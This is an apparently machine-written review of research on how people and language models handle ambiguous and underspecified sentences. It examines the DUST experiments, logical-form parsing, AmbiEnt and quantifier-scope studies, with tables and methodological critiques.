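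"Dickens" refers to a body of writing in "The girl read Dickens" and to a man in "The girl met Dickens." *When combinatorial processing results in reconceptualization* gives this pair and describes one theory in which such a word has an underspecified meaning that context fills in. *Speaker-Specific Cues Influence Semantic Disambiguation* cites a 2009 paper by Steven Frisson among the evidence that a word's related senses may share a core or underspecified meaning. If they do, a reader could understand the word in a general way without first choosing a sense.

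*The Mental Representation of Polysemy across Word Classes* describes Klein and Murphy's evidence against a shared meaning. They asked people to judge quickly whether phrases made sense. People were faster and more accurate at judging "shredded paper" after "wrapping paper", where "paper" has the same sense, than "daily paper" after "shredded paper", where the sense changes. Klein and Murphy concluded that people store the senses separately.

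Eye movements suggest that readers can at least switch more easily between related senses of a word than between unrelated meanings. In *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading*, people looked at a word for longer in total when the earlier context favoured its common meaning but later words required a rarer one than when the sentence kept the common meaning throughout. The increase was 77 milliseconds for words with unrelated meanings (from 362 to 439) and 25 for words with related senses (from 359 to 384). A general meaning that covers both senses would explain this difference, but so would separate senses that are close enough to make revision easy.

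The task can also affect how people interpret ambiguous words. Frances describes an experiment with sentences in which a man headed for the "bank" and only later words showed that he was swimming. These sentences made people more likely to think of the river sense of "bank" afterwards, but only if they had done a task that required thinking about the sentence's meaning. When the sentence mentioned swimming before "bank", the effect appeared consistently.

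### Good-enough processing

Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro proposed in 2002 that people usually understand language only well enough for the task at hand. Frances divides this "good-enough" account into three claims: people leave ambiguities unresolved, they use rules of thumb instead of a full grammatical analysis, and they process sentences deeply only when a task requires it. Swets and colleagues' results are mainly relevant to the first and third claims, and Dwivedi's to all three.

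Much of the original evidence came from people misreading sentences that have only one correct reading. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", people correctly said that the baby played in the crib, but many also said that Anna dressed the baby. The grammar does not allow that, because "the baby" is the subject of "played". Similarly, people who heard "The dog was bitten by the man" often thought the dog did the biting. These errors show that understanding can be superficial, but they don't show that people leave ambiguous sentences open, because in both cases people settled on a wrong reading.

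The errors replicate well. Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, found the lingering misreading again in four Czech experiments, using yes-or-no and open-ended questions. The cause of the errors is less certain. Frances describes another Czech experiment in which difficult sentences also increased errors unrelated to the tempting misreading, so some of the confusion may come from sentence difficulty in general.

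Of the 531 works that cited the 2002 paper by November 2022, Frances found only 21 that directly tested its claims on healthy adults. The evidence was mixed, and she judged the theory "too vague to be falsifiable" as it stands, since researchers could reconcile most results with it. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* uses "Some girl pushed every boy" to illustrate a related problem. The speaker may mean that a different girl pushed each boy, while the hearer imagines only one girl. Whether the hearer has understood well enough depends on what they need to do with the information.

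### Failing to notice

In Kurtzman and MacDonald's 1988 experiment, the best evidence here on whether people notice an ambiguity, few of the students reported noticing any. Yet when they accepted a continuation, they took 3,752 milliseconds to respond after an ambiguous sentence and 3,073 after a clear one. Ambiguity can therefore slow people down without their noticing it. Reading times alone, like those Swets and colleagues recorded, cannot show whether anyone noticed.

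Jokes like the one about the stranger in New York can make people notice a second reading, including when the ambiguity is one of scope. In another of Poesio's examples, a speaker announces that a man is mugged in New York every 11 seconds and then promises an interview with him, which makes sense only if the same man is mugged each time.

Asking people about an ambiguity can change what they do. *The Pragmatics of Quantifier Scope* notes that Kurtzman and MacDonald objected to experiments that draw attention to the ambiguity, because the unnatural task might bias the results. Someone's ability to list two readings when asked is therefore poor evidence that they considered both while reading.

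### How much readers and sentences vary

When Swets and colleagues asked who had done the scratching in the ambiguous sentences, readers chose the second noun, the princess, 57.8 percent of the time. This average could mean that every reader chose the second noun a little more than half the time, or that 58 percent of readers always chose it and the rest never did.

The spread between readers shows that neither is right. Each reader answered questions about 12 ambiguous sentences. If all of them had the same 57.8 percent tendency, chance alone would give their individual scores a standard deviation of about 14 points:

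√(0.578 × 0.422 / 12) ≈ 0.14

If each reader had made the same choice every time, the figure would have been about 49 points, but it was 22.2. Readers therefore differed in their preferences, but most did not follow a fixed rule. Frances describes memory capacity as one likely source of such differences. In a Spanish eye-tracking study, readers with a high memory capacity committed to one analysis more often than readers with a low capacity.

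The differences between Swets and colleagues' sentences could be due to chance. Preference for the second noun ranged from 25.0 to 81.3 percent, but only about 16 people answered about each sentence. The standard deviation across the 36 sentences is about 12 points, which is what chance would produce if they all had the same underlying preference. Dwivedi's range of 20 to 100 percent is much too wide to explain this way. Even with only 16 judges, a sentence with a true preference of 74 percent would almost never score as low as 20.

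Both sets of figures come from people who saw each sentence once, so they do not show whether a person would answer the same way a week later. Swets and colleagues' readers also made mistakes on about a quarter of the questions about clear sentences. Careless answers like these pull a measured preference towards 50 percent, and may help explain why Traxler and colleagues found a stronger preference, 70 percent, with nearly the same sentences.

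### A human benchmark for models

These results support comparing a model with people one sentence at a time, on the same task. Dwivedi's test is a suitable template because people chose between two continuations, and a model can assign a probability to each. Kurtzman and MacDonald's acceptance rates are less suitable because a student could accept both continuations.

By this standard, the roughly equal split that Wildenburg and colleagues proposed is often wrong. Suppose that 95 percent of people choose several trees for one sentence and 50 percent choose several diamonds for another. Cross-entropy measures how unexpected people's choices are, on average, given the model's probabilities:

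H(people, model) = −Σ p(people) log₂ p(model)

| Model's split | When people split 95/5 | When people split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 95/5 | 0.29 bits | 2.20 bits |

Lower scores are better. A model that always splits evenly does badly on the trees, and a model that always has a strong default does even worse on the diamonds. To do well on both, a model needs a default whose strength varies with the sentence, as people's preferences do.

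How often a model agrees with people is a poor substitute. In Swets and colleagues' data, a model that always chose the second noun would match 58 percent of human answers, but two human answers drawn at random would match only about 51 percent of the time (0.578² + 0.422²). Repeated samples from a model meant to reproduce the range of answers in a population should split in about the same proportions as the human answers, while a consistent preference for either noun may be acceptable in a model meant to behave like one plausible reader.

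A choice between continuations cannot show whether a model leaves a sentence unresolved, because a model that does so could still split its choices evenly or unevenly. The human evidence suggests varying the task instead, to see whether signs of commitment to one reading appear only when an answer depends on which reading is chosen.

People seldom notice ambiguities, so it is not unusual for a model to answer without mentioning one. An assistant may still need to meet a higher standard. People's choices about an isolated sentence show how readers tend to interpret it, but someone who asks whether to hang a painting with a cup has a particular meaning in mind, which may not be the most common reading.

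## What did the DUST experiments find?

The claim that language models show little uncertainty about underspecified sentences comes from two experiments by Wildenburg and colleagues. The first tested whether models could tell an underspecified sentence from a more specific version of it, and the newer models did fairly well. The second tested how models interpreted such sentences when nothing in the text mentioned underspecification, and every model did poorly. The models came out between 2019 and 2023 and are far weaker than the ones people use today, so the results may not apply to current models.

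### The dataset and the models

DUST contains 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each paired with a more specific counterpart. They come from three existing collections.

| Collection | Pairs | What the sentence leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 237 | Which reading the speaker intends | "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 273 | Whom or what a pronoun refers to | "Sue beat Sally because she had such a bad start" |
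| CLAIRE | 1,613 | A detail that an editor later added | "Do not slurp" |

Berzak, Barbu and colleagues (2016) created LAVA in *Do You See What I Mean?* to test whether a computer could use a video to interpret an ambiguous sentence. They generated the sentences from eight templates and a small vocabulary of chairs, bags, telescopes and people, which is why so many sentences in DUST describe someone called Andrei or Danny approaching a chair.

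CLAIRE consists of wikiHow instructions that an editor revised by inserting a word or phrase. Wildenburg and colleagues treated the earlier wording as underspecified and the revised wording as its more specific counterpart. For the Winograd sentences, they removed the ambiguity by changing the gender or number of one candidate, for example replacing Sally with John and "she" with "he". CLAIRE supplies 76 percent of the pairs, so an average over the whole dataset mostly reflects missing details in household instructions rather than ambiguity.

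The researchers tested six models: GPT-2 XL, Flan-T5 XXL, OPT-13B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They chose openly available models because they needed the probabilities of whole sentences. All were base models except Flan-T5, which was instruction-tuned.

### Recognizing an underspecified sentence

The first experiment compared two texts containing the same pair of sentences. One text correctly labeled which sentence was underspecified and which was more specified, and the other swapped the labels. A model that recognizes the difference should give the correctly labeled text a lower perplexity. Because the word "underspecified" may be rare in training data, other versions called the sentences ambiguous and unambiguous, or described them as containing little or a lot of information or detail. Four wordings and four arrangements of each pair gave 33,968 comparisons per model.

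This table shows how often each model gave the correctly labeled text the lower perplexity, overall and for three of Egg's types. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Overall | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 76% | 65% | 65% |
| OPT-13B | 55% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 53% | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

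To check that models could handle this format, Wildenburg and colleagues tried it on very positive and very negative sentences, using the labels "positive" and "negative". Every model preferred the correct labels at least 65 percent of the time, and the average was 75 percent. The format alone therefore seems unlikely to explain Flan-T5's failure on DUST, although "positive" and "negative" are much more familiar labels than "underspecified".

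Asking the models directly which sentence was more underspecified worked much worse. The researchers had three of them generate "A" or "B" as an answer, and GPT-2 was right 31 percent of the time, OPT 49 percent and Llama 2 48 percent. OPT answered "A" for 2,105 of the 2,123 pairs. Evidently, a base model's probabilities can contain some information about the difference between the sentences even when the model can't use it to answer a question.

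It is less clear what that information is. The more specific sentence is usually longer, so a model could do well by associating "more specified" or "a lot of detail" with length. In his thesis, Wildenburg gives average sentence lengths for an earlier version of the dataset. In most of the groups that remain in the published version, the specific sentences are one or two words longer. The pronoun sentences are an exception, averaging 15.34 words for the originals and 15.49 for the counterparts, and all the models did very badly on them.

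The poor results on pronouns may have other causes. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the Winograd sentences during training, which would make the original wording unusually predictable. Some of these sentences are also probably not underspecified in practice. In one example, Sue and Sally run at about the same speed and Sue beats Sally, so the "she" in "she had such a bad start" must be Sally. A model that treated this sentence as clear would lose marks, though most readers would also find it clear.

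The researchers also said the models might have relied on how hard a sentence is to parse instead of whether it is underspecified. So the first experiment shows that Mistral and Llama 2 could often match the labels to the right sentences, but not that they did so by recognizing missing or ambiguous meaning.

### Choosing a continuation

The second experiment was meant to be closer to ordinary language use. For each LAVA sentence, the researchers wrote two specific versions and two continuations, one for each reading. They joined the sentences and continuations in three ways:

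- with nothing in between
- with "That is,"
- with "Therefore, it is more likely that", followed by one continuation, "than" and the other continuation

The DUST experiments tested two predictions. After a specific sentence, a model should assign a lower perplexity to the continuation that fits the sentence than to the one that does not. The absolute difference between the two perplexities should be smaller after an underspecified sentence than after a specific one.

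The first prediction was that the fitting continuation would have the lower perplexity after a specific sentence. In most cases, this happened only slightly more often than expected by chance.

| Model | No connector | "That is" | "More likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 44.1% | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 49.4% | 59.1% | 50.8% |
| OPT-13B | 46.2% | 56.3% | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.2% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
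| Llama 2 13B | 51.9% | 53.8% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 56.1% | 69.0% |

Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct choices out of 474, the number of specific versions of the 237 LAVA sentences (two for each). Both versions of a sentence have the same pair of continuations, so a model that preferred "Danny had a telescope" after both would be right once and wrong once. A model that did this for every sentence would score exactly 50 percent. Scores near 50 percent therefore suggest that the added information made little difference to which continuation the model preferred.

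Mistral's best score was 327 out of 474. Among the 237 sentences, those it got right after both versions must therefore have outnumbered those it got wrong after both by 90 (327 − 237). With "That is", the difference was only 29.

The second prediction failed. No model had a significantly smaller gap after underspecified sentences than after specific ones. This result is the evidence for the claim that models show little uncertainty.

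### The yellow bag

One of the paper's examples shows how hard these gaps are to interpret. "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag" is ambiguous about who has the bag, while "Andrei looked at Danny while holding a yellow bag" means that Andrei has it. One continuation states that Andrei had a yellow bag, and the other states that Danny did. In the table, the number before each arrow is the perplexity gap after the ambiguous sentence, and the number after the arrow is the gap after the specific one.

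| Connector | OPT-13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.49 → 13.77 | 2.26 → 2.74 | 48.51 → 32.61 |
| "That is" | 5.07 → 6.03 | 2.42 → 5.54 | 12.81 → 13.32 |
| "More likely" | 1.47 → 1.34 | 0.68 → 0.23 | 2.91 → 5.84 |

The gap should grow from left to right, and it does in five of the nine cases. "That is" is the only phrase for which it grows in all three models.

Mistral's gaps of 12.81 and 13.32 are almost the same size, but the table does not show which continuation had the lower perplexity, so two different results would produce the same published numbers. Mistral might have favored Danny by 12.81 after the ambiguous sentence and Andrei by 13.32 after the specific one. It would then have had a default reading but also responded correctly to the word "while", with its preference changing by about 26 points. Or it might have favored Danny both times, with "while"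 having almost no effect.

The result also depends on how the gaps are averaged. Over the three connectors, Mistral's mean gap falls from 21.4 to 17.3, the wrong direction, but averaging the logarithms of the gaps instead makes the typical gap rise from 12.2 to 13.6. The raw average depends mainly on the cases with no connector, where the gaps are largest and Mistral's choices after specific sentences were no better than guessing. Wildenburg and colleagues plotted their overall results on a logarithmic scale, which reduces this problem, but they also averaged over the connectors. An effect that appeared only with the "more likely" wording could be hard to see in that average.

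### Three explanations for one result

In their results section, Wildenburg and colleagues write that the difference may be missing because models wrongly settle on one reading of an underspecified sentence, fail to settle on the only available reading of a specific sentence, or both. The abstract mentions only that models show little uncertainty about underspecified sentences, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarizes the paper the same way. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) summarizes it more favorably, saying that models can detect underspecification and partially resolve it.

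The poor scores on specific sentences count against the stronger claim. The researchers meant these sentences to be a baseline for how a model behaves when it has a firm interpretation. But in most conditions the models barely distinguished a continuation that fit the specific sentence from one that contradicted it. If a model has no firm interpretation of a specific sentence, treating an underspecified sentence the same way does not show that it has a firm interpretation of that one either.

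The absence of a significant difference is also not evidence that two quantities are equal. The gaps varied a great deal from sentence to sentence, so the test could have missed a real difference. To conclude that the gaps were about the same, the researchers would have had to set a limit below which a difference counts as none, and show that the plausible range for the difference lay within that limit.

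The 237 LAVA sentences also provide less independent evidence than 237 unrelated sentences would, because they all come from eight templates. According to Wildenburg, the sentences in each group use fewer than 40 different words. A quirk in how a model handles "with a telescope" could affect many of them.

### Unequal continuations

A model with no default reading could have produced the published results, because one continuation may be more probable than the other for other reasons. A model may assign a higher probability to "Danny" than to "Andrei", or to a new sentence that begins with whoever the previous one mentioned first. Some pairs may differ more, such as the paper's introductory example, where the two possibilities are that a chair is green and that it isn't. Negation changes both the length and the probability of a sentence.

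Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, such factors give one continuation an advantage of b, and that specifying the reading shifts the preference by k in one direction or the other. A model that considers both readings equally likely would then have these preferences:

after the ambiguous sentence: b

after the two specific versions: b + k and b − k

If b is 3 and k is 2, the gap is 3 after the ambiguous sentence. After the two specific versions it is 5 and 1, which also average 3. Whenever b is at least as large as k, the average gap stays the same even though the model responds to every specification. The model also prefers the same continuation each time, so it scores 50 percent on the specific sentences. The experiment's results were close to this in several conditions.

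The "more likely" connector reduces the problem, because both continuations appear in each text and only their order changes. That may be one reason four of the six models did best with it. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that their continuations sometimes read more like conclusions than what a writer would naturally say next. For example, if a sentence already states who had the telescope, "That is, Andrei had a telescope" only repeats it.

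The researchers may also have computed perplexity differently for different kinds of model. They used a software package documented in PyPI's *Language Model Perplexity (LM-PPL)*. Its example for models such as GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole text, including the part that both versions share, while its example for Flan-T5 computes only the perplexity of the continuation. If the researchers followed these examples, the size of a gap for models such as GPT-2 partly depended on how predictable the opening sentence was.

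Suppose a model assigns one continuation nine times the probability of the other, and each complete text has 16 tokens. The ratio of the two perplexities is then 9^(1/16), or about 1.15. The gap between them is 5.9 if the lower perplexity is 40 and 14.7 if it is 100, even though the probability ratio is the same. Ambiguous and specific sentences differ in wording and length, so their gaps could differ, or fail to differ, for reasons unrelated to interpretation.

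### Default readings do not cancel out

Opposite default preferences cannot cancel out in a measure that ignores their direction, despite what Wildenburg and colleagues suggest. The preferences in LAVA may not even be opposite.

*Trick or Neat* (2025) cites reading-time evidence that people generally attach an ambiguous "with" phrase to the verb, so they would take Danny to be using the telescope. LAVA's 48 sentences with ambiguous prepositional phrases all follow one template. A model that shares this preference could favor that reading in many of them, and its gap after the ambiguous version would be large each time.

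### Only ambiguous sentences

DUST's main novelty was that it included underspecified sentences that are not ambiguous. Experiment 1 tested them, but Experiment 2 used only ambiguous sentences, all from LAVA. Berzak and colleagues list two interpretations for 213 of the LAVA sentences and three for the other 24, so two continuations could not cover every reading of those 24.

The DUST paper says that 89 LAVA sentences contain "referential ambiguity or missing information", which could give the impression that some of them merely lack information. However, its table lists only 36 LAVA sentences of that type. The figure of 89 also appears in Wildenburg's thesis, which classifies the sentences differently. It equals the 36 pronoun sentences plus 53 that the published table puts under type 1, such as "Andrei approached Danny; Yevgeni, too". That sentence is ambiguous however it is classified,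 because it can mean either that Yevgeni approached Danny or that Andrei approached Yevgeni.

Experiment 2 therefore provides no evidence about sentences like "Don't spend too much", and little about the quantifier sentences at the center of Hobbs's theory. LAVA's vocabulary does not include "every", and its closest sentences are ones like "Claire and Bill moved a chair", where there may be one chair or two.

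Regneri and colleagues compared ambiguity with generality, which Experiment 2 did not do, but they used single words. They trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after replacing pairs of words with invented ones. Some invented words combined unrelated meanings, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmelade". Others covered two similar things, such as "papango" for mango and papaya. For this comparison, they tested models trained on texts that kept half of the original words.

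The researchers then gave the models sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" and replaced "one" with "marmelade". In the middle layers, this moved the models' activations towards those for a sentence about marmalade alone. For words like "papango", adding "mango" had no such effect. Regneri and colleagues concluded that the models resolved ambiguous words but left general ones underspecified. They acknowledged another possibility, that mango and papaya are already so similar that a shift between them would be hard to detect. The result is still a reason not to assume that a finding about ambiguous sentences will hold for sentences that merely omit a detail.

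### A more decisive test

A better experiment would keep the direction of each preference and use the specific sentences to correct for unequal continuations. Let c be the continuation "Danny had a telescope". An experimenter could measure its probability after the ambiguous sentence, after a version in which Danny has the telescope, and after a version in which Andrei has it. If the specific versions affect the continuation only by settling the reading, the probability π that the model gives to the reading with Danny is:

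π = [P(c | ambiguous) − P(c | Andrei has it)] / [P(c | Danny has it) − P(c | Andrei has it)]

For example, suppose the three probabilities are 0.0164 after the ambiguous sentence, 0.020 when Danny has the telescope and 0.002 when Andrei has it. Then π is 0.0144/0.018, or 0.8. As a check, if the probabilities for the continuation about Andrei are 0.0028, 0.001 and 0.010, in the same order, π is also 0.8, even though that continuation is less probable overall. Comparing the two continuations directly after the ambiguous sentence would give a ratio of nearly 6 to 1, although the model's preference between the readings is 4 to 1.

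If the two estimates disagree, something other than the reading is affecting the continuations. If a continuation is about equally probable after both specific versions, the denominator is close to zero and the method gives no usable answer. This is the right outcome for a model that doesn't understand the specific sentences, and an experimenter should exclude such cases before drawing conclusions about the ambiguous ones.

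A single continuation is still a fragile measure, because there are many ways to say that Danny had the telescope. To address this, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes grouping the possible continuations by meaning and adding up the probabilities in each group. The model could also generate the continuations itself. Liu and colleagues sampled continuations from each interpretation and measured how surprising they were after the ambiguous sentence, as Mo, Lu and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026).

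*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) used recurrent neural network grammars, which work out possible sentence structures as they process each word. It sorted the most probable structures by interpretation, added up the probabilities for each interpretation and divided by the total. This shows how the model splits probability between readings, without needing continuations. But the method works only when the readings have different structures, and ordinary chatbots do not produce a list of structures to sort.

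Whatever the method, an experimenter would judge the model's split against the choices of people who read the same sentences. For unambiguous sentences such as "Don't spend too much", the experimenter could instead check whether the model goes on to assume that the speaker means money, and whether it does so less often when earlier text also allows time or effort.

### Newer models

No one seems to have directly rerun Experiment 2 on newer models. The closest follow-up is by Mo and colleagues, who tested Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models on Chinese sentences. Their own dataset has 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 unambiguous sentences with 18 kinds of structure.

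In a task modeled on DUST, researchers showed language models an ambiguous sentence and a similar unambiguous one, in both orders, and asked which was more likely to cause ambiguity. On the researchers' own dataset, the 12 models were right between 51 and 56 percent of the time when they had to answer immediately. On a second dataset, the scores ranged from 26 to 62 percent. Most results improved when the models could reason step by step before answering.

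These scores are lower than Mistral's 74 percent in Experiment 1, but the language, sentences and tasks differ, so the comparison does not show that newer models have become worse at recognizing ambiguity. Mo and colleagues required a direct answer, while Wildenburg and colleagues compared the perplexities of labeled texts. When Wildenburg and colleagues required direct answers, the models they tested also did no better than guessing.

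A translation experiment is more relevant to uncertainty. Mo and colleagues had models translate the Chinese sentences into English and measured the entropy across translations with different meanings. Entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones, whereas Experiment 2 found no such difference. The models still leaned towards the dominant interpretation, so they did have default readings. Instruction-tuned models showed less uncertainty than base models.

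*Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) compared models with people on relative clauses that could describe either of two nouns, as in the earlier sentence about the maid and the princess. In English, people chose the first noun about 20 percent of the time and models about 10 percent. Both defaulted to the second noun, and the models did so more strongly. These are average response rates, so they do not show how sure a model was about any single sentence.

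## Do other tests of sentence meaning find the same default readings?

A model that gives only one reading of an ambiguous sentence may have committed to that reading or be unable to produce the other. DUST's second experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, because the models barely responded even to sentences with a single reading. Other researchers have had models translate ambiguous sentences into logic, write out the readings, judge statements about them or answer questions that depend on them. Their results differ, partly because some of the tasks are much harder than others.

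### Translating sentences into logic

Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, introduced AmP, a dataset that pairs each ambiguous sentence with two logical forms, one formula for each reading. For "The man saw the boy with the telescope", both formulas describe an event of seeing, a, in which a man x sees a boy y, and both mention a telescope z. They differ in how the telescope comes in:

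instrument(a, z)

have(e) ∧ agent(e, y) ∧ patient(e, z)

In the upper formula, the man uses the telescope to see. In the lower one, the boy has it.

In the main test, the prompt showed a model how to translate the parts of such a sentence but never a whole ambiguous one. For the telescope sentences, it gave separate translations of "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope". The model then had to combine these parts. The researchers tested 200 sentences of each type and counted how often the model's five most probable outputs included both correct formulas. The last column of the table gives the highest score among the seven models.

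| Type | Example | Readings | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The man saw the boy with the telescope | The boy has it, or the man uses it | 0% |
| Scope | Every cow saw a dog | Exactly one dog, or possibly several | 0% |
| Inverse scope | A cow saw every dog | Exactly one cow, or possibly several | 0% |
| Pronoun | Mary saw the woman and she smiled | Mary smiled, or the woman did | 4% |
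| Conjunction | The man drank and ate or swam | He drank and ate, or swam; or he drank, and either ate or swam | 15% |

These scores don't distinguish between being unable to write a formula and committing to one reading. Llama 13B never produced either formula correctly, so its zeros show inability. GPT-3.5 almost always gave one correct formula for the telescope and scope sentences, which looks like commitment, but it may have been unable to write the other formula. Its pronoun results are clearer because it could write both formulas. It gave one reading for some sentences and the other reading for others, but never both for the same sentence.

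The test also counts strings rather than readings. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues noticed that a model's five outputs tended to be variations on one formula. Suppose a model assigns 70 percent of its probability to one reading and 30 percent to the other, each spread evenly over ten ways of writing its formula. Its five most probable outputs will all express the first reading, so it will score zero, the same as a model that splits its probability 99 to 1.

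For the six models that made their probabilities available, the researchers also compared the two formulas directly. They found the least probable token in each correct formula and used its probability, m, to calculate a preference between readings A and B:

P(A) = m(A) / (m(A) + m(B))

The preferences tended to be extreme for the prepositional-phrase, scope and inverse-scope sentences, and closer to an even split for the other two types. These preferences are better evidence of a default than the top-five scores, but the calculation doesn't account for whether the model would write either formula. If the two lowest probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001, the model appears to have a 99 percent preference for the first reading, even though it would probably write something else. Llama 13B also received a preference score.

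People also had defaults, but weaker ones. Three annotators judged each of 80 sentences, 20 from every type except conjunctions. All three chose the same reading for 42 of them, about as many as one would expect if each annotator chose the more popular reading 80 percent of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). Their defaults also varied from sentence to sentence, as in Dwivedi's experiments, depending on the words. For example, they confidently gave some telescope-type sentences one reading and others the opposite one. Codegen 16B, a model trained largely on code, usually preferred the same readings as people on scope and pronouns. But it gave most sentences of the same scope or prepositional-phrase type the same extreme probability, so its default depended on the sentence pattern.

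### Prompts that contain both readings

In AmP's other experiment, each prompt included ten translated sentences of the type being tested. The share with one reading rather than the other ranged from 0 to 100 percent. If three of the ten translations used the reading in which every cow saw the same dog, an ideal model would give that reading a probability of 30 percent for a new sentence.

On ordinary scope sentences, some models came close to matching the proportion of each reading in their prompts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues added up the differences between prompt and output proportions for the two readings, and Vicuna 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, scored 0.17. If all its outputs were valid formulas, its proportion of each reading was off by about 8.5 percentage points on average. Codegen 16B did almost as well.

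The researchers also calculated the mean squared difference between a model's probability and the proportion in the prompt. Codegen 16B did well on both kinds of scope sentence, scoring 0.03, but on pronouns it scored 0.10, the same score a model would get by ignoring the examples and always answering 50 percent.

The scope results show that these models could write both formulas after seeing examples, and that ten examples were enough to override a strong default. They do not show that the models were uncertain about any particular sentence. The program searched for the most probable output, so a model that produced the one-dog reading 30 percent of the time must have given it the higher probability after some prompts and not others, perhaps because of the wording or order of the examples.

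### Stating the readings in words

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs, about 35 percent of them ambiguous. One pair is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple." The second sentence contradicts the first if John and Anna are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else. Linguistics students and the researchers wrote an unambiguous version of the ambiguous sentence for each reading.

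In the best-known test, researchers told the model that an ambiguity affected whether a claim was true, gave it four worked examples and asked for the different readings. Crowdworkers accepted GPT-4's answers for 32 percent of a sample of 50 pairs, and no other model scored above 18 percent. The corresponding figure for AmbiEnt's own rewrites was 90 percent. That is not a human score on the same task, because the crowdworkers judged rewrites by trained linguists instead of writing their own.

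The prompt said that the sentences were ambiguous and asked for more than one reading, so these failures show an inability to identify the readings rather than a commitment to one of them. Even some of the accepted answers were doubtful. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" leaves open whether following his dreams is what his mother advised or what he does instead. ChatGPT's answer added that he therefore does, or does not, follow his dreams, but did not identify what was ambiguous.

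In another test, the models judged four statements about each possible reading. A model that firmly accepted only one reading of a sentence would get half of them right:

| Statement | Correct answer | Answer about the reading it accepts | Answer about the reading it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence may mean this | True | True | False |
| It does not necessarily mean this | True | False | True |
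| It cannot mean this | False | False | True |
| It can only mean this | False | True | False |

A score of 50 percent could therefore come from complete commitment to one reading or from guessing. GPT-4 scored 63 percent, and the other models scored between 50 and 58 percent. For 76 percent of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. A model committed to one reading would not do this. GPT-4 seems instead to have accepted whichever reading the statement mentioned.

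People are much better at recognizing readings than at noticing them unprompted. On average, 94 percent of crowdworkers accepted all the correct readings of a sentence when they saw them listed. They were also somewhat too willing to accept readings, and accepted 47 percent of the distractors, which were imperfect paraphrases of the sentence.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test based on continuations, which didn't require models to make statements about language. They sampled 100 continuations of each unambiguous rewrite and measured how much less probable these became after the ambiguous original. They did the same with a distractor made by replacing one noun, for example "school" with "library". A model passed if the continuations of every true reading fit the ambiguous sentence better than those of the distractor. The four models they could test passed 69 to 81 percent of the time, compared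 with 33 percent by chance. Flan-T5 did best, although none of its written disambiguations had been acceptable. But the test is easy enough that a model with a strong default could pass, because even its less probable reading was still about a school and not a library.

### Recent models

GPT-4's 32 percent is out of date. Current models have little trouble identifying the sense of a word when the context makes it clear. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right sense about 95 percent of the time.

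Recent models can also find many ambiguities when told to look for them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of a series of business tasks and required models to identify exactly three. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 96 percent of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92 percent, GPT-5.1 88 percent and DeepSeek 3.2 83 percent. Some of these were inconsistent facts or missing context rather than ambiguities in the sense used here, and being told how many to find must have helped.

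*AMBROSIA* (2024) tests whether models can turn ambiguous questions into database queries. On this benchmark, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 covered all the readings for only 16 percent of the ambiguous questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.5 percent. Both produced about half of the readings overall, the same share a model would get by writing one correct query for each question with two readings. A model that the researchers trained to give several interpretations covered all the readings 74 percent of the time. The task is therefore learnable, and GPT-5.4's low score is probably due more to how it tends to answer than to an inability to write the missing queries.

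### Quantifier scope

*Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) tests preferences and sensitivity to ambiguity separately. It notes that world knowledge can reverse the usual preference for direct scope. For example, "Every conference attendee attended a networking event" suggests that they all attended the same event.

For the test of preferences, the researchers collected 153 sentences for which at least three quarters of people had chosen the same reading. The models chose between two statements, each compatible with a different reading. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 98 percent of the time, more often than individual people did (90 percent). When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentence, GPT-4 still chose the majority's answer 75 percent of the time, because one statement was often more plausible by itself. The other 23 points must have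 come from the sentence. Llama 2 7B did no better with the sentence than without it.

GPT-4 clearly had default readings, and like people's, they varied with the content of the sentence. But the researchers had selected sentences with one strongly preferred reading and required GPT-4 to choose between readings, so the test could not show how much probability the model assigned to the other reading.

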